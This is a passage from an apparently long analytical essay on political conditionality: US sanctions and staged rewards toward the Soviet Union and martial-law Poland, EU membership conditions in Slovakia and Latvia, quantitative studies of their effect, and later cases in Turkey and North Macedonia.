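The measures did not shorten either man's sentence. On 18 July, as news of Carter's decision spread, Soviet officials let Shcharansky's mother see him for the first time since his arrest sixteen months earlier. They did not let her give him the food she had brought, according to a broadcast reproduced in Past Daily's *Middle East Talks at Leeds Castle*. The end of his trial a few days before is at least as likely to be the reason for the visit as Carter's decision on the computer.

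Moscow released Ginzburg and four other prisoners in April 1979 in exchange for two Soviet spies held in the United States. Shcharansky left in another exchange in February 1986. Source notes in the Office of the Historian's *July–December 1978* cite a White House file on US–Soviet prisoner exchanges from May to July 1978, so American officials were working on exchanges before or while Carter blocked the computer. The spies were a better inducement than the computer because only the United States could release them, while a French company could supply a computer.

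The Office of Technology Assessment thought the Soviet government was unlikely to give up its power to suppress dissent, which it considered vital, in exchange for imported technology. But the office noted that the government had shown some flexibility about individual dissidents, and had allowed or forced several prominent critics to emigrate. It was a bad time to ask for more than that, since Time saw the trials as a sign of the Kremlin's growing alarm about movements for greater freedom.

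Carter's measures also lacked clear terms. He was responding to trials that had already ended, and meeting a public demand to overturn the verdicts would have required Soviet leaders to admit that their courts had convicted innocent men. They could exchange prisoners without admitting that.

### When other countries will sell

By the mid-1980s, some American officials considered the oil controls a failure. Lionel Olmer of the Commerce Department compared Soviet purchases of oil and gas equipment from the United States and six allied countries in a 1985 draft memorandum (Reagan Library, *Economy* file on the Soviet Union). The American share had fallen from 35.8% in 1975 to 0.5% in 1983. Two of the allies now supplied 48.3%, and Soviet gas production was growing.

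Olmer blamed the controls, but several other things changed during the period his figures cover. The United States tightened its restrictions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and again after the crackdown in Poland. Even before Carter required any licences, credit gave Soviet buyers a reason to prefer European suppliers. In 1977 West Germany and France together provided about $7 billion in official export credits to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, while the United States provided less than $1 billion.

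His memorandum is more convincing on how the licences drove customers away. An American company might get permission to sell a drilling rig but not to teach Soviet workers to operate it, whereas a European competitor could do both. Like the yearly renewal of tariffs, case-by-case licensing also made the benefit hard to rely on, but a buyer of technology could respond by finding another supplier.

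The Soviets could not always find another supplier easily. In October 1978 they set a deadline for buying oil technology from the American company Teledyne. After the deadline passed, Odom (1978), in *Weekly Report*, told Brzezinski that it had been a bluff. The Soviets would have had less reason to wait if they had had an equally good offer elsewhere. The Office of Technology Assessment thought American firms might keep their lead in oil equipment for only two or three years under an embargo, so any leverage had to produce results quickly.

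The allies were unwilling to help for long. West Germany's foreign ministry said after the TASS decision that it would never link exports to events inside the Soviet Union, and German law gave it no means to do so. The dispute grew after Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981. President Reagan banned American equipment for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and in June 1982 he extended the ban to American firms' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American licences. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that French, British, Italian and German companies defied him. He lifted both bans that November, after the allies agreed to consider stricter technology controls and to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives.

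### Three conditions for Poland

American sanctions on Poland itself lasted longer and had clearer terms. On 13 December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who led both the government and the Communist Party, declared martial law and interned thousands of members of Solidarity, an independent trade union that had attracted almost ten million members in little more than a year. Reagan responded by suspending several benefits, including landing rights for the Polish airline LOT, fishing in American waters and government-backed credit. He set three conditions for restoring them: an end to martial law, the release of political prisoners, and talks between the government, Solidarity and the Catholic Church.

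The three conditions carried very different risks for Jaruzelski. He could formally end martial law while keeping many of its powers in ordinary legislation, and he could release prisoners but watch them closely. Serious talks with Solidarity, however, would mean recognising an organisation that could bring the country to a halt.

In October 1982 the Polish parliament passed a law dissolving Solidarity, and Reagan took away Poland's MFN status, announcing the measure as a response to the ban. Poland had held the status since 1960 and did not depend on a Jackson–Vanik waiver, so he needed another legal ground. According to a White House summary in the Reagan Library, the US trade representative had to find that Poland had broken a promise to increase its imports by a set percentage.

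The main concessions and rewards then followed in this order.

| Polish action | American response |
|---|---|
| 22 July 1983: martial law formally ends | November 1983: Washington agrees to discuss rescheduling Poland's debts to governments |
| Release of several prominent prisoners | 1984: fishing rights restored |
| 21 July 1984: amnesty for political prisoners | 3 August 1984: LOT landing rights and full scientific exchanges restored |
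| December 1984: release of the Solidarity leader Bogdan Lis | December 1984: Washington stops opposing Polish membership of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) |
| September 1986: release of almost all remaining political prisoners | 19 February 1987: MFN status and eligibility for official credit restored |
| April 1989: Solidarity becomes legal again | No sanctions from 1981–82 left to lift |

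The 1984 amnesty is the clearest example of this method. It covered 658 imprisoned members and supporters of Solidarity, according to The Nation's *Polska Amnestia* (1984). Thirteen days later, the White House restored the flights and exchanges. In a statement held by the Reagan Library, it described this as part of Reagan's "step-by-step approach" and indicated that carrying out the amnesty fully would improve the atmosphere for further steps.

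Washington lifted its most important economic sanctions last. When Reagan (1987) announced their end, he said he had consulted the Polish government, the Church, Solidarity and America's allies. Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity's leader, and Pope John Paul II had been urging him to act for months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Deal for Poland*. Their support made it harder to argue that he was abandoning the people the sanctions were supposed to help.

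### Why small steps reduce the risk

Small steps ease Drezner's problem of who goes first, because neither side has to risk everything it has offered at once. Suppose a ruler would lose 12 by freeing all his political prisoners, has been promised benefits worth 20 in return, and gets nothing if he refuses. He must move first, and he doubts that the other government will keep its promise. Some governments in its position would deliver all the benefits, while others would deliver none. Freeing everyone at once is worthwhile only if he thinks the chance of delivery is above 60%, because 0.6 × 20 = 12.

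If the exchange is divided into four equal parts, he gives up 3 and receives 5 in each. He loses only 3 if the other government cheats after the first release, because he stops there, and he gains 8 overall if it is honest throughout. The first step is worthwhile if he thinks the chance of honesty is above about 27%, because 0.27 × 8 is about equal to 0.73 × 3. He can therefore agree to the staged exchange even when he thinks the other government will probably cheat.

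Staged relief also reduces the giver's risk. Washington could restore LOT's flights and wait to see how Jaruzelski treated the people he had released before offering anything more valuable. Every completed step also gave each government some evidence of the other's intentions.

Fishing rights and flights suited this method because Washington could suspend them again. The Dresser plant did not, because Washington could not take back the knowledge once the Soviets had it. A seller can stage a technology sale by supplying parts, training or maintenance over several years, but only if the buyer cannot learn to manage without them or find them elsewhere.

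### What the steps could not secure

Polish authorities could also take back their concessions. The Nation noted that under the 1984 amnesty, anyone who repeated his "crimes" before the end of 1986 would have to serve the rest of his sentence. Police arrested Bogdan Lis again in February 1985, two months after his release had helped Poland's case for IMF membership. They also arrested Adam Michnik, one of the best-known prisoners freed in 1984. When the authorities released both men in 1986, Washington in effect rewarded some of the same concessions a second time.

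A government that is rewarded for each prisoner it releases may have a reason to keep taking prisoners. Washington reduced this danger by withholding MFN status and credits until Poland had released almost everyone. When Reagan lifted those last sanctions, he warned that the United States would watch for any reversal of Poland's progress, according to Papers Past's *President Reagan lifts trading sanctions*. But he could no longer offer these rewards for further concessions, and he would have had to impose new sanctions to punish a relapse.

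Some demands are also hard to meet in stages. A government can free prisoners a hundred at a time, but once it legalises a national opposition movement, its opponents immediately have a way to organise. The danger to the ruler may then rise sharply, even if the earlier steps were gradual. Jaruzelski met the first two American conditions but left the third largely unmet. Reagan lifted the sanctions anyway, and Solidarity remained illegal for another two years.

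He may have been right to settle for this. The Christian Science Monitor's *US is lifting the last of its economic sanctions against Poland* reported that analysts expected little practical effect, because Poland had never sold much to the United States. Its exports there had fallen from $427 million to about $250 million a year. Losing about $177 million a year hurt a country short of foreign currency, but recovering it was a small reward for putting one-party rule at serious risk. Keeping the sanctions might have lost Washington the goodwill of the Church and Solidarity without bringing talks any closer.

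### Why Poland released its prisoners

The dates in the table show that Washington responded to Polish concessions, but not that Jaruzelski made them to obtain American rewards. He had several other reasons for doing so.

Poland owed Western banks and governments about $25 billion and could not make its payments. At first this gave Washington little leverage. Western banks saw the military government as a sign that Poland could be trusted to repay, and reached an agreement with it in April 1982, as Komornicka (2024) recounts in *Epilogue*. Soviet loans and raw materials were not enough, however, and after martial law ended Poland returned to talks with its government creditors and sought to join the IMF. American opposition to its membership probably mattered more than tariffs, because the IMF could open the way to much larger sums.

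Debt is a better explanation for the concessions of 1983 and 1984 than for the final amnesty. Poland joined the IMF in June 1986, three months before that amnesty, so membership cannot have been the reward for it. Jaruzelski still needed new loans, and Western governments influenced whether he would get them. He may therefore have hoped that the amnesty would improve his standing with all of these governments, including the European ones that had already lifted most of their restrictions.

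The Church gave him a less humiliating way to compromise. Pope John Paul II visited Poland in June 1983, and martial law ended the following month. Church leaders helped negotiate an offer under which four leaders of KOR, an opposition group that had advised Solidarity, could go free if they stayed out of politics. They refused, but were freed anyway in the 1984 amnesty. It came on the eve of a national holiday marking forty years of communist rule, so the government could present it as generosity rather than obedience to Reagan.

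The prisoners' refusal also made holding them more damaging to the government, since each trial drew attention to Solidarity. But the movement's weakness may have contributed to their release too. By 1986 it could no longer organise strikes as large as those of 1980 and 1981, so Jaruzelski could release its leaders with less fear of losing control. Both explanations are plausible, and we cannot distinguish between them from the dates alone.

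*Empowering Revolution* (2015), CatholicPhilly's review of a history by Gregory Domber, points out that Polish leaders in 1981 saw martial law as a lesser evil than a Soviet invasion. If they did, compromising with Solidarity risked an invasion as well as the loss of an election. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, gradually made an invasion less likely. This change came too late to explain the 1984 amnesty, but it helps to explain why the release of 1986 lasted and why the government could consider sharing power in 1989.

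Domber's *Empowering Revolution* (2014) draws on archives and interviews with Polish and American officials and opposition leaders. It argues that the United States strengthened a particular part of the Polish opposition, while Soviet policy unintentionally encouraged democratic change. On this account, American policy had influence that did not depend on Jaruzelski's wish for trade. Throughout the 1980s, American money helped the Solidarity underground print and distribute its publications. This funding also made the official bargain riskier for Jaruzelski, because the government rewarding him for freeing opponents was helping to finance their movement.

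The American steps most plausibly influenced the timing and extent of the prisoner releases, and are a much weaker explanation for what followed. Strikes in 1988 convinced the Polish government that it needed Solidarity's cooperation, and the two sides negotiated partly free elections for June 1989. That summer Poland gained a non-communist prime minister, an outcome that Bjork, in *Solidarity Comes to Power*, describes as the result of constant improvisation. American policy began to move faster only between 1988 and 1990, according to *Der kuriose Triumph des Marxismus?*, when Poland's leaders were already conceding far more than the release of prisoners.

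## How EU membership conditions worked in Central and Eastern Europe

Poland's new leaders, like most of the governments that replaced communist rule, hoped to join the European Union, which meant much more to them than flights, fishing rights and lower tariffs. In June 1993, at a meeting in Copenhagen, the EU's leaders promised membership to the associated countries of Central and Eastern Europe if they met certain conditions. Ten post-communist countries had joined by January 2007.

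### From Copenhagen to the final vote

The Copenhagen criteria, which Grabbe reprints in full in *The EU's Transformative Power*, required a candidate to have stable institutions that guaranteed democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. The candidate needed a market economy that could withstand competition inside the EU, and the ability to take on the obligations of membership, chiefly the EU's existing body of law. EU leaders also made accession depend on the EU's own capacity to absorb new members. Candidates had little control over this, so a country could meet every demand made of it and still have to wait.

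The EU did not formally judge any candidate by these criteria until 1997. Most of its association agreements allowed it to suspend trade benefits if a government violated democratic principles or human rights, but it never did so.

| Stage | When | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Association agreement | From 1991 | Free trade in industrial goods, phased in over up to ten years |
| Application | 1994–1996 | Ten post-communist governments asked to join |
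| Commission opinion | July 1997 | A judgement on each country against the criteria |
| Opening of talks | 1998 or 2000 | Five countries began in 1998 and the other five in 2000 |
| Checks and negotiation | 1998–2002; to 2004 for Bulgaria and Romania | 31 chapters, mostly of EU law, with a public report on each candidate every year |
| Approval | 2003 for the first eight | Votes in the members' parliaments and the European Parliament, and referendums in the candidate countries |
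| Entry | May 2004 or January 2007 | Eight countries, then Bulgaria and Romania |

The European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote opinions on the applicants. In December 1997 the member governments followed its advice and chose the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia for the first membership talks, along with Cyprus. They held back Bulgaria, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania for economic reasons and Slovakia for political ones.

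In the accession talks, candidates could bargain mainly over extra time to adopt costly rules. Vachudova (2001), in *The Leverage of International Institutions on Democratizing States*, puts EU law at about 80,000 pages, none of which a candidate could change. Commission officials compared each country's laws with EU law, and the two sides provisionally closed a chapter of the talks once the candidate had carried out the reforms or promised to. From 1998 the Commission also gave each country a list of tasks with deadlines and tied EU aid to them. These lists went well beyond trade, covering prison conditions in Latvia and the conduct of elections in Slovakia. The EU cut its aid to Poland in 1998 because Poland had not met the conditions.

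The candidates accepted some terms that hurt them. A Hungarian official told Grabbe in 1997 that "accession on any terms is better than no accession". In 2001 several candidates agreed that their citizens might have to wait up to seven years after entry to work freely in the older member states.

Factors other than merit also influenced the EU's decisions. In December 1999 it agreed to open talks with the remaining candidates, including Bulgaria and Romania, although the Commission thought only Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia were making solid progress. Many of the officials Grabbe interviewed thought NATO's war over Kosovo that spring had made the difference, because Bulgaria and Romania had let NATO bombers use their airspace. The EU still made Bulgaria set a date for closing a nuclear power station and told Romania to reform its children's homes before talks could begin.

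Even after the talks ended, any one member state's parliament could have blocked the 2004 enlargement by rejecting the accession treaties. Nine of the ten countries joining that year held referendums, and all nine approved membership, with the yes vote ranging from 54% in Malta to 93% in Slovakia.

### What membership was worth

The final deal, struck in December 2002, set aside roughly €41 billion for the ten new members in their first three years, before subtracting their payments into the EU budget. They could expect less generous farm and regional subsidies than Greece or Portugal had received, but the sums were still large for poor countries. Slovakia's income per head, for example, was 41% of the EU average in 1997, according to the Commission opinion reprinted in The Slovak Spectator's *European Union reports on Slovakia's candidacy for membership* (1997).

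Slovakia sold 41% of its exports to the EU. The association agreements had already opened most industrial trade, so membership mainly added access for farm products and protection from the sudden import restrictions the EU could still impose on outsiders. Membership also gave governments a vote on rules their exporters had to follow anyway.

A country lost more by staying out of the EU as its neighbours moved closer to joining. Vachudova points out that trade, investment and aid shift towards countries on their way to joining, and that credit-rating agencies adjusted their ratings after reading the Commission's reports. A country that the EU left behind could therefore lose business to its neighbours, whereas Soviet exporters were no worse off than before when Congress denied the Soviet Union low tariffs.

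EU membership also mattered for security. A country's chances of joining NATO depended partly on its standing with the EU. For the Baltic states, which NATO left out of its 1997 expansion, EU membership was the closest substitute.

### Mečiar's Slovakia

Vladimír Mečiar, the populist who had led Slovakia when it separated from the Czech Republic in 1993, won his second election as party leader in 1994. He formed a coalition with the far-right Slovak National Party and a small workers' party. In *Complying with the European Union's Democratic Conditionality*, Pridham (1999) calls what followed "creeping authoritarianism". The coalition restricted the opposition's role on parliamentary committees and tried to expel the opposition Democratic Union from parliament on a procedural pretext. Mečiar fought with the president, a former ally who had become too independent for him. Investigators later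 linked the secret service to the kidnapping of the president's son.

The EU sent Slovakia so many formal protests, called démarches, that the word entered everyday speech around Bratislava. In its opinion of July 1997, the Commission found that they had brought "no noticeable improvement". Slovakia was the only one of the ten post-communist applicants to fail the political test. The Commission criticised the government for ignoring the Constitutional Court, misusing the police and secret services, and failing to pass a promised law on minority languages. It also noted that the economy had grown by nearly 7% in each of the previous two years and that Slovakia could meet the economic criteria in the medium term.

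Mečiar's government replied that the Commission had exaggerated a few problems of transition. That September Jozef Kalman, a deputy prime minister, complained of inaccuracies in the opinion and said he was "firmly convinced" that EU leaders would invite Slovakia to talks anyway, according to European Voice (1997). He may not have been as confident as he sounded, but the EU had given him some reason to be. It had never suspended Slovakia's association agreement, even though firms close to the government depended heavily on exports under it. Vachudova notes that suspension would also have hurt Western producers, and that the EU acted promptly when candidates broke the agreements' trade rules but never when they broke the political ones.

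Even a fully credible threat might not have persuaded Mečiar to comply. He had built his support on hostility to the Hungarian minority and on selling state companies to his friends. Independent courts could have examined those sales, and concessions to the Hungarians would have angered the Slovak National Party, whose votes he needed. In the external incentives model, this means his adoption cost was very high.

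European pressure may have restrained Mečiar slightly. Vachudova credits it with deterring his government from expelling the Democratic Union from parliament. Pridham gives some of the credit to the Liberal International, the worldwide association of liberal parties, which publicly defended the party. He adds that nobody can know whether Mečiar would have gone further if the EU had kept quiet.

EU leaders were careful to exclude Slovakia's government without ruling out the country's membership. In the spring of 1998, with an election due that September, the EU's external relations commissioner, Hans van den Broek, said that Slovakia would certainly join and that the timing was "in the hands of the Slovak government".

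Mečiar's party came first with 27% of the vote, but four opposition parties won 93 of the 150 seats and formed a government under Mikuláš Dzurinda. They had campaigned on a promise to meet all the EU's requirements and catch up with the first group of candidates. The coalition included the party of the Hungarian minority, and in July 1999 parliament passed the minority language law the Commission had asked for. By the end of that year the EU had judged that Slovakia met the political criteria. Talks opened in 2000, and Slovakia finished them in 2002 together with countries that had started two years earlier.

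The EU's offer to Slovakia hardly changed between 1997 and 1999, but the Slovak government did. Reforms that had threatened Mečiar were useful to Dzurinda's coalition, whose members had recently been treated unfairly by the state, and gave it a success to show voters. An outside offer that a ruler refuses can therefore still work if a rival who would lose much less by accepting it has a fair chance of replacing him.

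### How the offer reached the opposition

To explain how the EU could influence governments that resisted its demands, Vachudova (2001) separates passive leverage, the attraction of membership, from active leverage, the deliberate use of conditions. She finds that until 1994 the EU relied mostly on attraction, which encouraged governments already committed to reform but had almost no effect on the nationalists who ruled Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria. From 1995 it judged candidates publicly. Spaventa (2007), in *Europe Undivided*, a review of Vachudova's book on the subject, objects that she never defines active leverage clearly. A loose definition makes it easy to credit the EU with any change that followed.

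Her later chapter, *Democratization in Postcommunist Europe*, follows five countries through the elections that removed their illiberal rulers: Romania in 1996, Bulgaria in 1997, Slovakia in 1998, and Croatia and Serbia–Montenegro in 2000. She identifies two ways the EU helped before these elections and two ways it helped afterwards.

Before the elections, the prospect of EU membership gave opposition parties something to agree on. Slovakia's opposition ranged from Christian Democrats to former communists, and its leaders disagreed about much of economic and social policy, but they could all accuse Mečiar of losing the country its place in Europe. Their shared dislike of him might have united them too, but European politicians also made clear which partners they would accept. The Socialist International took years to admit Slovakia's former communists as full members, partly because some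 of their leaders were tempted to make a deal with Mečiar. The former communists never joined his government, although Pridham, who describes the episode, doubts that the International's caution had much to do with it.

The opposition parties also changed what they stood for. Few had been especially liberal in the early 1990s. Vachudova reports that many politicians moved towards European positions on minorities and the economy, some out of conviction and others because they saw an opportunity. Western parties and foundations trained the opposition parties' officials and helped write their programmes. The Democratic Union, founded shortly before the 1994 election, drew heavily on the programmes of West European liberals because Slovakia had little liberal tradition of its own. Some businessmen who had profited from corrupt privatisation also changed sides, because they now wanted courts that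 would protect what they had acquired.

After the elections, the EU could apply its conditions directly, because the new leaders had promised progress and the Commission's yearly reports showed whether they were delivering. Investors also came to treat progress towards membership as a sign that reforms would last, so any later government that reversed them would drive investors away. Vachudova considers the effect on the defeated parties the most important. The nationalist party that had ruled Croatia in the 1990s and the former communists in Romania both returned to office within a few years and kept working towards membership.

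Her evidence is stronger for parties than for voters. In 2001 she argued that the EU's criticism taught part of the electorate that nationalist governments were not leading them into Europe. In the later chapter she no longer claims that the wish to join changed how people voted, and writes that people in all five countries had more immediate reasons to reject their rulers. She does cite other political scientists who find that the prospect of membership affected votes. Pridham found that the Slovaks who knew about their parties' links abroad were mainly educated voters, who were already less likely to support Mečiar.

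Foreign donors also paid for Slovak civic groups, election training and monitoring, and they could have done so without the EU's conditional offer of membership. Slovak activists later passed on their methods to groups in Croatia and Serbia. The offer gave the work in Slovakia a goal that most voters shared, but we cannot say how much the money and training would have achieved without it.

### Latvia changes a rule

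In Latvia the EU got what it wanted from a sitting government. After independence in 1991, Latvia did not give automatic citizenship to people who had settled there under Soviet rule, most of them Russian speakers. The law let them apply only during set periods, or "windows", which depended largely on age. By 1998 fewer than 10,000 of the country's 700,000 Russians had gained citizenship this way, according to Statewatch's *Latvia*.

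Max van der Stoel, who dealt with national minorities for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), had recommended specific changes. In early 1998 the EU made integrating non-citizens one of Latvia's short-term tasks. On 22 June parliament abolished the naturalization windows and let stateless children born since independence become citizens at their parents' request, without a language test. Van der Stoel said the amendments met the key elements of his recommendations (OSCE 1998).

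Fatherland and Freedom, the prime minister's own nationalist party, led a group of deputies who forced a referendum on the amendments. On 3 October voters approved them by 53% to 45%, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *REFERENDUM APPROVES FAR-REACHING LIBERALIZATION OF LATVIA'S CITIZENSHIP LAW*. The residents whom the law excluded from citizenship could not vote.

Russia had also demanded the changes and threatened economic sanctions. The Jamestown Foundation's *LATVIA EASES NATURALIZATION OF NONNATIVE POPULATION* reports that Russia had enlisted the EU's support. But Latvian nationalists used Russia's demands to discredit the European recommendations, so Russian pressure may have delayed the reform. A government anxious to escape Russian influence had a much better reason to please the EU than to please Russia.

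The concession also posed little immediate threat to Latvia's leaders. Applicants still had to pass examinations in the Latvian language and history, so new voters would join the rolls gradually. Some politicians could lose votes in later elections because of the reform, but it did not expose the government to immediate defeat or its members to prosecution. Van der Stoel had also specified what to change and could confirm that parliament had done it.

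Kelley's *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* compares membership conditions with efforts to persuade governments by advice, criticism and appeals to shared standards. She examined how Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania treated ethnic minorities in the 1990s, using case studies, statistics and estimates of what would have happened otherwise. She found that conditions motivated most policy changes, while persuasion often shaped their content. Persuasion alone rarely worked, and when it did, domestic opposition was usually weak.

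Kelley's finding fits Latvia well. Van der Stoel proposed what the reform should contain, and the prospect of EU membership gave politicians a reason to adopt it. In Slovakia, Mečiar did not pass a minority language law despite the same offer, because hostility to the minority helped him stay in power.

### What the numbers show

Case studies of candidates do not show whether countries without an offer did just as well. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2007), in *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighborhood*, tested this with data on 36 countries, including nearly all the post-communist states and the EU's Mediterranean neighbours. They recorded what the EU offered each country in each year from 1988 to 2000 and compared it with the country's democracy score four years later, since change often comes through an election. The score was Freedom House's political rights rating, converted to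 a scale from 0 (no democracy) to 6 (full democracy).

They ranked the offers by size, from nothing through partnership and association to membership, and by how credible the EU's promises and threats were. They also accounted for income, life expectancy, trade with the EU, a shared land border and the number of democratic neighbours. The table gives the average difference in points between countries with each offer and those with none. The middle column pools all the observations. The last column compares each country only with itself at other times, which removes lasting differences such as history or religion.

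| EU offer | All observations | Within the same country |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership, low credibility | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| Association, low credibility | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| Association, high credibility | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| Membership, low credibility | +3.1 | +1.1 |
| Membership, high credibility | +3.2 | +1.2 |

A credible offer of membership was associated with a gain of more than three points in the first comparison but only 1.2 in the second. The smaller figure is the better estimate, because the countries that received the offer differed from the rest in many other ways. Even so, 1.2 points is a fifth of the distance between dictatorship and full democracy.

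The comparison with "no offer" may overstate these effects, because that group has only six observations, all from communist countries in 1988 or 1989. A more useful comparison is with the next best offer, credible association. Moving from credible association to credible membership went with a gain of 0.9 points across all observations and 0.6 within countries.

Membership was the only offer with a consistent effect on democracy. Partnership and weak association agreements did not reliably correlate with more democracy. When Schimmelfennig and Scholtz switched to Freedom House's civil liberties rating, only a credible membership offer still had a statistically significant effect. *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighbourhood* (Schimmelfennig and Scholtz 2008), the published version, extended the period to 2004 and reached the same conclusion.

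The figures are less informative about credibility. In the table, a doubtful offer of membership works almost as well as a firm one. The gap is wider in the statistical model that the two researchers preferred, and wider still when they left out countries that were already free.

Their biggest problem is that the EU made its firmest offers to countries that were already reforming. They classed membership as credible for Hungary from 1993, but Hungary had held free elections in 1990, so the offer may have had no effect on its high score in 1997. Measuring democracy four years later does not solve this problem. Excluding the countries that were already free helps more, and they still found an effect of membership in the remaining 280 of the original 388 observations.

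### Would they have democratized anyway?

Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic would almost certainly have reformed without the offer of EU membership. All three had competitive elections and reforming governments before the EU promised anything. Vachudova attributes this to strong opposition movements that had grown up under communism and were ready to govern when it fell. Neither wealth nor distance from the West explains which countries reformed early, since Poland was poorer than Bulgaria in 1989, and Slovakia and Croatia reformed later despite being close to the EU's borders.

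The objection is harder to settle for the countries that turned illiberal first. Voters often remove governments when the economy is bad, and Bulgaria's rulers fell after an economic collapse in the winter of 1996–97. Slovakia had no such collapse, but strong domestic forces were working against Mečiar. Eurozine's *The End of Illiberal Democracy in Slovakia?* stresses free media and civic groups, and argues that the opposition parties were too weak to do much. *Combatting Illiberalism in the Heart of Europe* credits both civic mobilisation and cooperation between the parties. Turnout rose from 76% in 1994 to 84% in 1998, which suggests that the civic campaigns reached many people who might have stayed at home.

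Vachudova replies that the benefits of membership were obvious by 1990, yet opposition parties in these countries became moderate and united only seven or eight years later, once the EU had begun to judge their governments. The new leaders then carried out painful reforms and used the EU's requirements to justify them. The timing only partly supports her, because the opposition could also have learned to cooperate after seven years of bad government, and politicians may cite a foreign requirement to defend something they would have done anyway.

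Vachudova cites research by David Cameron, who found that between 1991 and 2001 the ten post-communist candidates expanded rights and liberties to levels similar to those in many EU members. Over the same decade, the average level of rights and liberties fell in the other post-communist states, excluding the western Balkans. But the EU's offer was far from the only difference between the two groups. Most countries in the second group had spent seventy years under Soviet rule, and many had never been independent before.

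Ukraine is a closer test of what happens after an illiberal government falls. Mass protests brought Viktor Yushchenko to the presidency in the winter of 2004–05. His government asked the EU for the prospect of membership to help secure its reforms, but the EU refused. The reforms soon stalled in a divided parliament and a corrupt administration, and his party did badly in the election of March 2006. Vachudova thinks the EU's conditions might have helped, but she warns that the period was too short for firm conclusions and that Serbia also reformed slowly, even with the prospect of membership.

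The offer of membership probably did not bring down Mečiar or the rulers of Romania and Bulgaria. It does more to explain how quickly reforms followed and why later governments were willing to continue them. Slovakia's new leaders had a list of tasks, a yearly public assessment and a realistic chance of joining the EU with their neighbours, all of which Yushchenko lacked.

### Why conditions were favourable

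An offer that works through the opposition requires an opposition that can win elections, as Mečiar's opponents could. Although critical, the Commission's 1997 opinion described Slovak elections as free and fair, and civic groups and foreign monitors worked to keep them so. In Belarus, the EU enforced its political conditions more strictly than elsewhere in the former Soviet Union, but President Alexander Lukashenko had made sure that his rivals could not vote him out. The comparison is imperfect because the EU was not offering Belarus membership, but it is hard to see how a larger reward would have worked through an opposition that had no route to power.

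Public support for joining was also broad enough that Mečiar never openly rejected membership, even though his coalition partners disliked the idea. Since voters already wanted to join, his opponents only had to show that he stood in the way. If most Slovaks had regarded the EU as an enemy, its criticism might have helped him. Foreign supporters feared such a backlash and kept their involvement in the 1998 campaign discreet.

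No other power offered anything comparable. Russia was poor and unstable in the 1990s, and its market could not replace the EU's. A government that the EU turned away might still have good relations with Moscow, as Mečiar's did, but it could not get similar subsidies, investment or security there. Many EU members were indifferent to enlargement or would have been relieved to see some candidates drop out, so the threat of exclusion was credible.

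Finally, EU membership would not have worked properly without many of the reforms. Goods, money and people move freely between EU countries, so each member relies on the others' inspectors, courts and border guards. A new member would also vote on laws that bound the rest. The existing members therefore had practical reasons to insist on competent officials and independent judges, and the candidates could see that these demands were more than a pretext. Vachudova estimates that about three-quarters of the requirements were changes that most observers would recommend for any stable democracy with a working market economy.

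Ordinary trade depended less on political reform than membership did. The Commission found that Slovakia's association agreement had on the whole operated satisfactorily under Mečiar, despite some disputes. European firms could buy Slovak steel regardless of how he treated the opposition, but their governments would have found his conduct harder to ignore if Slovakia had joined and he had gained a vote in EU decisions.

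## When the EU's promise weakened or the reward had already been paid

Slovak voters in 1998 had good reason to think that a new government could bring their country into the EU and that Mečiar's could not. In later cases, only one of those two expectations was justified. Turkey and North Macedonia made difficult changes and then found that existing members might keep them out anyway. Hungary joined in 2004, so after 2010 its government could weaken the courts without losing the membership that earlier governments had worked to obtain.

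### Turkey before and after 2005

The EU made Turkey an official candidate in December 1999, twelve years after it applied. The Turkish parliament then passed reforms that earlier governments had resisted for decades. In 2002 it abolished the death penalty in peacetime and allowed broadcasting in Kurdish. In 2003 it reduced the powers of the National Security Council, through which the generals had supervised elected governments, and in 2004 it closed the special courts that tried political cases. That December, EU leaders decided that Turkey met the political criteria well enough to begin membership talks in October 2005.

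The promise had become much weaker by the time the talks opened. Under the EU's terms, the talks were open-ended and their outcome was not guaranteed. The terms also allowed for permanent limits on Turkish workers' right to move to other member states. France had just amended its constitution so that Turkey could join only if French voters approved. Angela Merkel, who became Germany's chancellor that November, preferred a "privileged partnership" short of membership.

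The dispute over Cyprus further damaged Turkey's bid to join the EU. In April 2004 Turkish Cypriots voted for a United Nations plan to reunite the island and Greek Cypriots voted against it. A week later Cyprus joined the EU under its Greek Cypriot government, which gained a veto over Turkey's progress. Turkey refused to open its ports to Cypriot ships, and in December 2006 the EU froze eight of the 35 negotiating chapters in response. France and Cyprus blocked others in later years. Turkey has provisionally closed only one chapter, on science and research.

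The dates also help test the rival explanation, that the AK Party, in office from 2002, wanted reform only while it was weaker than the army and the courts. Reform slowed in 2005 and 2006, when the party was still vulnerable. The army publicly threatened to intervene in politics in 2007, and in 2008 the Constitutional Court came within one vote of closing the party. The party still needed the protection that EU rules offered, so the EU's fading promise explains the first slowdown better. The fading promise does not explain as well the much harsher repression that followed the protests of 2013 and the attempted coup of 2016. By then the party controlled the institutions that the EU wanted to make independent, and even a firm promise of membership might not have persuaded it to give up that control.

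Turkey also lost less by abandoning reform than most candidates would have. It had been in a customs union with the EU since 1996, so its factories could already sell there without tariffs. In March 2016 the EU needed Turkey to stop migrants from crossing to Greece, and it offered money, visa-free travel and faster accession talks in return. The EU paid the money but withheld visa-free travel because Turkey would not narrow its anti-terrorism law. Because the EU needed its help so badly, Turkey had little reason to fear being cut off completely.

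Member governments declared in 2018 that the talks had come to a standstill. The Commission's annual report of November 2026 found that the causes had still not been addressed and that legal action against elected officials and opposition figures had intensified, according to The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026).

### North Macedonia's new name

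North Macedonia is a clearer case of a doubted promise, because it did what Greece had asked. Greece objected to the name "Macedonia", which it shares with a Greek region, and from 2009 it blocked the accession talks that the Commission recommended each year. In June 2018 the two governments agreed on "North Macedonia". More than 90% of those who voted in a referendum that September supported the agreement, but turnout was only 37%, too low for the result to be valid. Prime Minister Zoran Zaev then needed a two-thirds majority in parliament, and in January 2019 he got it with one more vote than required.

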